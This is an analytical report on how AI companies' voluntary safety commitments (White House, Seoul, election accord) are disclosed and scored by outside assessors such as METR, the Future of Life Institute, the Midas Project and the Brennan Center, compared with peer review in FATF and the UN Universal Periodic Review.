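The sixteen companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to explain in its framework at what point it would consider a risk intolerable, how it would keep its models below that point, and what it would do if it could not. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They were still to share withheld details with trusted bodies such as their own governments.

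Few voluntary promises are easier to check than a promise to publish a document by a certain date, but the available counts give only a rough picture. At least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number before that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If the total was 12, at most five companies had a framework when 2025 began. The others published theirs either in the last weeks before the summit or after it, and the total does not show how many met the earlier date.

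The 12 companies also include two, Magic and Nvidia, that were not among the 16 original signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, covers frameworks from both, as well as from nine original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. At least nine of the 16 had therefore published a framework by August 2025, though not necessarily by the deadline.

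A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out much of what the commitments asked for. METR found that nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Cohere's set none. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell when Cohere would have to act, but it does not by itself prove a breach, because the commitments allowed companies to define intolerable risk in other ways.

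### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework mainly describes what a company intends to do as its models become more capable. OpenAI's framework, as the company described it in 2025, has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High or further develops one that reaches Critical. Eleven of the frameworks METR compared also cover protecting model weights.

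How useful a threshold is to a monitor depends on its wording. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, praised Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but urged the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. If a threshold depends on a phrase such as "significant help" to an attacker, a company and its critics can read the same test result differently. A company can also rewrite its framework, so a monitor needs to know which version was in force when the company made a decision.

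A system card is a report on a particular model, which the developer usually publishes when it releases the model. It typically covers the model's capabilities, limitations, safety test results and safeguards. Companies decide for themselves which releases need one. In their 2025 answers to the OECD, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a card or an addendum with every model release, while OpenAI wrote that it typically does so for releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks.

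System cards can contain details that others can confirm. OpenAI told the OECD that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined its GPT-4o model before release, and it referred readers to the system card. It also named METR and Apollo Research as outside organisations whose test results it had reported. Naming them makes a false claim riskier, because either organisation could publicly contradict it.

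Outside evaluators may not be entirely free to publish their findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one arrangement in which they could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the findings. The company supplied its own summary of the main findings.

A periodic risk report covers a company's overall position at a given date. It typically describes how the company's models could cause severe harm, what they can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk the company believes remains. Because the report isn't tied to a release, it can also cover models that only the company's own staff use. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included such reports since it was rewritten in February 2026.

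These documents are most useful when an outsider reads them together. If a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, a reader can check the next system card for the result. The reader can see if the result is missing, but would need access to the model or the company's records to find out that a published result is wrong.

### One answer taken apart

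The OECD's 2025 form has a question about information security, with sub-questions on protecting model weights and on insider threats. Several companies had already promised to protect unreleased weights in the 2023 White House commitments, so the answers are relevant to that promise. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question at some length. The table sorts six of its claims.

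| Claim in OpenAI's answer | Kind of claim | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has published six measures for securing AI infrastructure | Checkable fact | The post is public, but the answer doesn't specify which measures OpenAI has put in place |
| It runs a programme that rewards people who report security flaws | Checkable fact | Anyone can read the programme's terms and report a flaw |
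| An independent third party audits its security at least once a year | Checkable fact, if OpenAI releases proof | The answer names no auditor and gives no date or findings |
| It adapts its controls as AI becomes more capable | Description of intent | There is no date or measure by which OpenAI could fail |
| Only people whose roles require it can reach unreleased model weights | Not checkable from outside | A tester would need access records or an ordinary employee's account |
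| It monitors for unusual activity by insiders | Not checkable from outside | Job advertisements may show that a team exists, but not what it catches |

Outsiders cannot check the claim about who can access the model weights, the one most relevant to the White House commitment. A company that allows many exceptions to its controls could make the same claim as one with strict controls.

OpenAI also states that its practices are "aligned with" recognised standards, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets this standard, but a company can call itself aligned without a certificate. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI mentions gathering evidence for ISO 27001 and for SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a company's controls. This suggests that audits take place, but a reader would need to see a certificate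 or report to know what they covered.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of their submissions an independent party has audited, and give the auditor, date and findings. If OpenAI's answer included these details, readers could treat the yearly audit it reports as evidence rather than only a claim. The details could also make OpenAI's claim about access to weights more credible, provided the auditor had tested the access controls.

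Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence that directs readers to two sections of the company's Transparency Hub. Most of Anthropic's other answers do the same. The hub may contain more detail than OpenAI's paragraphs, so the short answer is not evidence of weaker security. But Anthropic can update the hub at any time, so someone who follows the link a year later may not find the text that supported the original answer.

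### A common form or a company's own documents

The two answers show why a common questionnaire does not by itself make companies comparable. Bogen and colleagues found that the first 24 submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about specific models, and one focused on specific models. About a third used links extensively. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out, and few gave figures such as error rates from their safety tests.

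Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detailed answers than they had the resources to give. These companies could link to existing frameworks and system cards, whereas smaller organisations with fewer published documents tended to answer in the form itself. On its own, the questionnaire was therefore least informative about some of the companies that readers most want to know about.

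The tick-boxes in version 2.0 should make comparison easier. On insider threats, for example, an analyst can count how many companies vet staff before hiring them and how many monitor for unauthorised access. But a tick does not show how thoroughly a company does either. The OECD also lets companies skip the security tick-boxes and describe their overall approach instead. If the largest developers choose that option, their answers may be as hard to compare as before.

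Documents that companies design themselves are usually better on the technical details of a particular model. A system card can explain how testers tried to make a model misbehave and how often they succeeded, details that the OECD's 2025 form did not specifically request. But each company picks its own subjects and measures, which makes it hard to compare how well companies manage risk. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most others, while Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields and do not focus only on catastrophes.

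Companies that choose what to report on can also more easily publish good news and leave out the rest. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed what 13 model providers disclose about the effects of their models after release. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes the study, which found better reporting on how people use the models but continuing gaps on harms and serious incidents. Companies get good publicity from figures on popular uses but may face lawsuits over figures on harm. The OECD's common questionnaire reduces this problem because every company gets the harder questions, and readers can see when a company replies vaguely.

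Some omissions are justified on security grounds. Publishing certain details could help thieves steal model weights, and describing how testers got a model to assist with a biological attack could help someone repeat it. Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. OpenAI told the OECD that it describes its training data only at a high level, partly to protect trade secrets. That may be a fair reason, but readers can judge an omission better if the company states whether it is for security or commercial reasons.

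Companies can also publish a good deal about their security without weakening it. An attacker would gain little from knowing the auditor's name, the date of the last audit or the standard it used. It would also be of little use to know that the auditor tried to reach the weights from an ordinary employee's account, as long as any weakness found has since been fixed. The OECD may request non-public supporting information about details that must stay secret, but its staff have no role in judging whether that information supports the company's claims.

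## Scores given by outsiders from public documents

Companies that report to the OECD opposed any ranking of their answers, but outsiders can rank companies without their agreement. Academics and campaign groups have turned public promises into indicators and scored each company on them using what it publishes. This method can cover companies that never filled in a questionnaire, but it depends on what companies chose to publish, and a scorer's decisions about weights and missing evidence can change a company's rank.

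### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on their 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 judgements in total. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so the scores reflect only what companies had shown by then. Several of those companies have since changed their policies.

The scorers used only information that companies had deliberately disclosed, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. They argued that this was fairer because each company then controlled its own score. They began with blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and the terms of programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. For each company and indicator, they then asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question and read the documents it found. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked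 at the company's flagship.

Two of the four authors separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial. But two people who answered "yes" at random half the time would agree on about 240 judgements, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

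The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with four points (13%). OpenAI led Anthropic by only one point, and the two scorers had at first disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so the study is weak evidence that OpenAI had documented more than Anthropic. It is strong evidence that OpenAI had documented more than Apple.

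Some points were much easier to earn than others. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it has to do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership helped companies earn the point for joining a forum that shares information on risks, but one point adds only about three percentage points to a company's score. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September (69% versus 45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices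 already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects which companies signed first and is weak evidence about whether signing changed what they did.

### What a zero means

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues scored this commitment on three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The reported average across the 16 companies was 17%, or eight of 48 possible points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other eleven companies earned none.

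The paper reports this result inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives the average as 22.9%, which is 11 points. The text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, but the table of scores gives it all three points, which accounts for the whole difference between the two averages. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero. The average across all 30 indicators is 53% either way.

A zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it published too little evidence of what it did. Companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, the sixth. A company that protected its model weights with strict controls but published nothing about those controls would have kept the commitment on weights and still scored zero. The 17% therefore reflects how much public evidence existed and is a poor estimate of how well companies protected their weights.

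A lack of published information is stronger evidence of a breach under the sixth commitment, because the companies had promised to publish. OpenAI scored zero for reporting its flagship model's limitations. Unless the scorers missed a document or set the bar too high, that score is evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

At least one company earned each of the three points on weights, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could publish something too without weakening their security.

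The scoring method also gave companies points for indicators that did not apply to them. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was about 84%. Scorers could have avoided this by marking an indicator "not applicable" and leaving it out of the company's total.

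Wang and colleagues recommend two changes besides more precise wording. Governments should tailor commitments to each company or its role in the industry, as the White House did in 2024 when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in a set of commitments on sexual abuse images. Commitments should also let the public verify compliance, for example by requiring each company to publish a report after six months listing what it did to meet each commitment. Wang and colleagues cite a web page where Anthropic already matches its commitments to its actions.

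The reporting requirement would do the most to make later scores meaningful. If companies had promised to report on all eight commitments, a scorer could count a failure to report on any of them against the company. Wang and colleagues also want the reports to explain what a company did differently because of its promise, which no score based on existing documents can show.

### Grades from an expert panel

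The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of fixed yes-or-no criteria. Its summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey sent to the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for every previous edition.

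Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer gave one letter grade per domain, in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or were split.

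| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
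| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Letter grades can make small differences in score look large. Alibaba Cloud passed and xAI failed, but the gap between their scores is smaller than the gap between Alibaba Cloud's score and Meta's.

The four companies that did not answer the survey hold the last four places. Answering helps a company's grade directly, because it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and it also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Meta and Google DeepMind used the survey to share some details of their whistleblower arrangements. But a company with few safety practices has less reason to fill in a survey about them, so the low grades may be largely deserved.

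The index measures how good reviewers think a company's safety practices are, so a company that promised little could keep every promise and still fail. Some indicators do concern promises, including the Seoul commitments and reporting under the Hiroshima Process. Others cover benchmark results, military work and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely.

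Changes in grade are also hard to attribute to changes in conduct. xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh. Reviewers criticised its testing and cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But xAI had also stopped answering the survey, Robert Trager had joined the panel, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so part of the fall may reflect changes in measurement.

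The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It did not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. Wang and colleagues faced the same lack of evidence but gave zeros.

### Trackers of the Seoul and election pledges

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. None earned more than a B- and six received an F, according to the group's announcement, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reposted as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

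At least nine of the sixteen companies had published a framework by August 2025, while the announcement implies that six did everything the commitment required. Both counts can be right, because a company could publish late or leave out something it had promised to include. None of the six got an A. The grades presumably reflect the quality of the frameworks too, so they are not a simple count of kept promises.

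METR's comparison of safety frameworks describes which elements the policies share and where they differ, but it doesn't grade them. Readers must decide whether, for example, a framework without capability thresholds is good enough. Companies have less to dispute in such a comparison, but readers who want to know whether a company kept its word have to make the final judgment themselves.

Some companies received credit just for making a promise. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no safety framework, and reports that they received credit in that domain only for signing relevant safety commitments. But Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish such a framework. A scorer checking whether companies keep their promises should count those signatures against the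 two companies once the deadline has passed.

In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 companies and organisations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, objected at the time that the promises were unenforceable and included no way to measure progress.

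*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) tries to gauge the progress of companies that signed an accord on deceptive AI in elections. Signatories could report through the accord's website, a formal inquiry by Senator Mark Warner, or the Brennan Center's own requests. Brennan Center staff rated how substantial and complete each company's claims were, using a method described in the report's appendix. They looked only at what the company wrote and the pages it linked to, assumed good faith, and did not check the claims against outside information. A company that described its work thoroughly could therefore get a good rating even if its products had spread deceptive content.

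The Brennan Center rated each promise as met, partially met or not met, and treated a missing reply as "not met". In its rating sheets, one company that had not answered the email received "not met" for that source on all eight promises. The company's composite ratings were better, with four promises met, three partially met and one not met, because it had given evidence elsewhere. Combining several sources reduced the effect of an unanswered email, but only for companies that had reported elsewhere.

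The Brennan Center also published its emails with companies, which show that asking them directly can yield little information. In December 2024 it asked what specific actions they had taken under each numbered promise. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs replied the same day with a link to an update on its election work, and the chip designer Arm sent one paragraph. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon twelve days after the deadline, described the company's general approach to responsible AI and did not mention elections.

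Google answered the 2023 White House commitments one by one. On model weights, it wrote that it stores its models within its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework, and described its work with industry partners. It did not describe a programme for detecting insider threats or any limits on which staff can access the weights. Google may well have both, but even when asked directly, it did not provide the evidence a scorer would need.

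The accord covered only the 2024 elections. In June 2026, Verified Voting (2026), an American non-profit that works on election technology, published an open letter asking companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to issue regular transparency reports.

### Why scorers disagree about the same company

Scorers differ in what they are trying to measure and in how they treat missing evidence.

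| Scorer | What the score covers | Evidence | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight White House commitments | Companies' own documents to the end of 2024 | A zero |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice in general | Documents, survey, benchmarks and news to June 2026 | Each reviewer decides |
| Midas Project | The Seoul commitments | Public fulfilment | The company falls short |
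| Brennan Center | The 2024 election accord | Companies' written accounts and linked pages | "Not met" |

Wang and colleagues put OpenAI one point ahead of Anthropic, while the Future of Life Institute's panel put Anthropic first. OpenAI's lead in the earlier study comes from a single White House commitment, in which the companies promised to help address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about AI. OpenAI received two of the three points for this commitment and Anthropic none. On the other 27 indicators, Anthropic leads by 24 points to 23. The Future of Life Institute has no similar indicators, so the two results could differ even if neither company had changed its conduct after 2024.

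Weighting also matters within a single study. Google beats Microsoft by 23 points to 22 when every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% when every commitment does. The order changes because the commitments have different numbers of indicators. Public reporting has seven, each worth one-seventh of that commitment's score, while rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two, each worth half. Google did better on public reporting and Microsoft on rewards, so weighting commitments equally favours Microsoft. Neither method is wrong, but the White House never stated whether some commitments mattered more than others.

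Assessments of Meta's record on children differ with the evidence used. Wang and colleagues gave the company the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which fight child abuse. They noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, which also uses news reports, called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million. Meta got a D- for current harms.

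Both assessments of Meta can be right. The White House text committed companies only to "protecting children", and a partnership with a child protection group is a step in that direction. Judging whether children are safer requires evidence about outcomes, which companies are unlikely to volunteer in the documents that Wang and colleagues searched.

The scorers' views also affect grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute gives a sixth of the overall grade to existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in that domain. Without it, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, a B-, but the top three would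 stay in the same order. The panel's outlook therefore gives more reason to doubt the harshness of the grades than the order of the leading companies.

### Promises that companies rewrite

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The institute's reviewers say that OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

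Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed this pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reviewers describe the new text as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on competitors.

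The case for such a condition is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic later endorsed having an option to slow or pause development, which, according to the institute, would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop together on verifiable terms. The reviewers want companies to promise to pause unilaterally, because if every company makes its restraint depend on the others, each has an excuse to continue. The two sides disagree about whether one company's pause would lead others to slow down, and the scores provide no evidence on that.

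The change creates a problem for anyone scoring promises. Suppose a model reaches a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready, a rival is close behind, and the company carries on. This would breach the old promise but may comply with the new one, as long as the company considered pausing. A scorer who checks conduct only against the current policy would therefore score the company higher for having weakened its promise.

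Scoring a company against the original text of its policy also has problems. The company may have good reasons to revise the policy, for example because a test turned out to measure the wrong thing. Holding it to the first version forever would discourage precise promises, since vague ones rarely need rewriting.

The panel's single grade for safety frameworks combines these matters. Anthropic got a B-, the highest grade in that domain. Reviewers praised its definitions, risk tiers and provision for outside review of its risk reports, but criticised its retreat on pausing. The grade alone does not show that Anthropic's framework, the most detailed, had become weaker on one of its most important points.

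A better record would report separately how demanding the current policy is, whether the company followed the version in force when it made each decision, and what it has added or removed since the first version. It should give the date of each change and the company's reasons. A company that drops a safeguard a week before a model would have triggered it deserves more suspicion than one that drops it two years earlier. Outsiders can do much of this by saving each version of a policy, although they may not know how close the company's unreleased models were to a threshold.

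Commitments made to governments are easier to score in one respect, because a company cannot edit the text of the White House or Seoul commitments on its own. But the Seoul text lets each company define which risks it considers intolerable, so a company can still change much of what it has promised in practice by rewriting its safety framework.

### What the companies reply

Some companies say they have kept commitments for which scorers gave them no credit. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. The commitment asks companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" and does not specify that the information must be private, so Meta's reading is at least possible. Salesforce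 pointed to its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems, which it could do by adding a sentence to the programme's terms.

Mistral objected to the whole approach after coming last in the 2026 index. It told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses can adapt the models and add the safety controls they need. The company also argued that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. In an AFP report carried by NDTV, it said that the index's framework does not suit how it develops models.

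This objection is partly valid for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly control once people have downloaded the weights. But Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy however it releases its models, and it had promised the framework at Seoul. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. Mistral had no duty to answer, but by not doing so it missed a chance to explain which questions did not fit.

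Scoring criteria can also be a poor fit for Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because companies there tend to follow laws and government standards, including drafts, and make fewer voluntary commitments of their own. A scorer who looks mainly for company-written frameworks may therefore miss practices that a Chinese developer adopted because a regulator required them. The reviewers took some account of this, and the institute attributes the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to the regulatory environment. Those grades may fairly describe how safe the companies' practices are, but they are not evidence that either company keeps voluntary promises.

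## Peer review and independent assessment in other voluntary schemes

Assessors in some other voluntary schemes can demand more evidence, unlike outsiders who score AI companies from public documents. Four long-running schemes cover money laundering, human rights, oil and mining revenue, and biological weapons. The money laundering scheme is the strictest, with foreign experts spending about three weeks questioning officials and banks. Under the biological weapons scheme, which is the loosest, each government fills in a yearly form that nobody routinely checks.

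### Money laundering: separate ratings for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, but 205 jurisdictions have committed to them "at the highest political level", according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*. FATF assesses its own members, and nine regional bodies assess the other jurisdictions.

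Each assessment covers technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, assessors check whether a country has the laws, regulations and institutions that the recommendations require, and rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each recommendation. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low.

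Suppose a country's law requires banks to report suspicious payments and covers everything FATF asks for. The country gets the top rating for that recommendation. But if banks file only a handful of reports a year and investigators never open them, the country should get a low rating for its use of financial intelligence. A single combined grade would hide this difference. FATF tells countries that sound laws matter, but that using them and getting results matters more.

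The gap between laws and results is large. FATF's own 2022 stocktake found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84% of outcomes in the world's least developed countries as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

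A low rating for results does not show whether a government is unwilling to act or lacks trained investigators. The same month, FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with low capacity. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) describes these assessments as a way to put the reforms with the most impact first.

### How FATF assesses a country

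FATF runs its assessments in rounds, and the current one began in 2024. It plans to complete this round in six years, starting with countries that have old assessments, high risks or large financial sectors (FATF 2022). It published the round's first two reports in December 2025, then adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026, Canada and Türkiye in June, and Mexico and the United States in October (FATF 2026).

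FATF (2024) sets out the steps of an assessment in the October 2024 edition of its procedures, which it amended again in June 2026. The country being assessed has to demonstrate that it complies, so missing evidence counts against it. If the country misses a deadline, the assessors can complete their report with the information they have.

Seven months before the assessors visit, the government submits information on laws that have changed since its last assessment. Three months later it sends evidence of results, such as statistics and completed cases. Other governments can report how well the country has cooperated with their investigations, which gives the assessors evidence that the country does not control. The country sees this feedback and can respond to it.

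The team usually has five or six experts in law, finance and law enforcement, most of them from other FATF members. Their visit typically lasts 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings. If they think an official's presence would stop a bank's staff from speaking openly, they can ask to meet the staff in private. They can also request documents, which the government may redact where necessary.

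At least 29 weeks then pass before the report reaches the Plenary, the meeting where FATF's members make decisions. In that time, the country comments on two drafts. Reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own also check the report for quality and consistency, but they cannot change it.

The FATF Plenary discusses each report for about three to four hours, focusing on a short list of disputed issues. It can change the report only by consensus, so a country can't get a rating raised with the support of just a few other members. FATF publishes the report after a further quality check.

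This kind of peer review takes a lot of experts' time. FATF requires every member to lend people for the work, and members that have not provided their share by June 2031 must pay a charge.

### From a poor rating to the grey list

Countries with good results go into regular follow-up and report on their own progress after three years. Those with more serious weaknesses go into enhanced follow-up, where experts from other countries analyse that progress. FATF refers a country to its strictest process, run by its International Co-operation Review Group, if the assessment meets any of these conditions:

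- The country is partially compliant or non-compliant with at least 15 recommendations.
- It has one of those ratings for at least three of six recommendations that FATF singles out, such as those on checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions.
- Its effectiveness is moderate or low for at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two that are low.
- Its effectiveness is low for at least six outcomes.

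A country with perfect laws could therefore still face the strictest process because of poor results. But a country with good laws and a moderate rating for all 11 outcomes would avoid that process, because none of its ratings is low. FATF can also refer a country for other reasons, including a consistent failure to cooperate with other governments.

FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, a measure that includes cash and bank deposits. This focuses its attention on the countries that matter most to the international financial system. FATF may therefore treat two countries with the same ratings differently because one has a larger financial sector.

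A country under active review usually has a year to correct its main weaknesses, or two years if it is among the least developed. If it has not done enough by then, FATF agrees a new plan with deadlines and seeks a commitment from the country's political leaders. FATF then adds the country to its public list of countries under increased monitoring, which most people call the grey list.

If the country refuses to commit to the plan or makes too little progress, FATF can ask its members to have their banks apply stricter checks. If the failure continues, FATF can call for countermeasures against the country. Banks and governments carry out these measures, since FATF cannot fine anyone or close an account. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that grey-listing informs how US banks assess risk, but does not by itself require extra checks on every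 customer linked to the country.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026, including Kenya, Kuwait, Venezuela and Vietnam. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, which left 18. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the more serious blacklist. FATF has called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and told Myanmar it would consider them if progress did not improve by February 2027.

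To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and receive another visit, usually for two days, from a team of at least five people. The team checks that the reforms are in place and that the country is sustaining them. Thomson's reasons for the October removals mostly concerned activity beyond passing laws. Monaco, for example, had seized more property suspected to come from crime, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had become better at identifying and investigating terrorist financing.

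The best documented way to game FATF's system is to adopt the required laws without using them much. A law counts towards the technical rating if it is in force by the end of the assessors' visit, so a government can improve that rating by passing one shortly beforehand. The effectiveness ratings limit the benefit, because a law that is a month old will have produced few investigations or convictions.

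Members can also protect themselves through the rules, because those that could be listed help decide how bad a result must be to put them on a list. During a review of its procedures that began in 2019, FATF rejected a proposal to lower the threshold for closer scrutiny, a decision that may have spared some major economies from the grey list.

### Human rights: states question other states

In the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, governments question one another in public. Each of the 193 UN members is due for review about every four and a half years, according to dpa-AFX's *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026). The first cycle began in 2008, and the fourth runs from 2022 to 2027. States are reviewed partly on human rights treaties they have ratified, which are binding, but the review's recommendations are not binding.

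*Fortify accountability fulcrums like UPR to deliver on gender equality* (Shukla, 2026) describes the three main sources of evidence available to the reviewing states. The government writes a national report, UN bodies compile their own information, and civil society groups and human rights institutions contribute to a summary. The UN information and the summary can contradict the government's account, but no team visits the country to settle disagreements, and no panel decides which account is correct.

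Each reviewing state has little time to speak in a Universal Periodic Review (UPR). One hundred states took part in Rwanda's review on 21 January 2026. The review allots 140 minutes to speakers from other states, or 84 seconds each if 100 of them share it equally. China, Malawi and Ecuador formed the "troika", a group of three states that assists with the review. Rwanda received 286 recommendations, according to *Rwanda's Statements during the Adoption of its Fourth-Cycle UPR Outcome* (Government of Rwanda, 2026).

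The reviewed state then decides which recommendations to support and "notes" the others, which in practice means it has not accepted them. The Council adopts the outcome three to four months after the review, in a meeting that gives each state 60 minutes. Magazzeni (2026) criticises these meetings as formalistic because speakers mostly discuss which recommendations the state has supported. He wants governments to use the time to present a plan for carrying out those recommendations before the next review.

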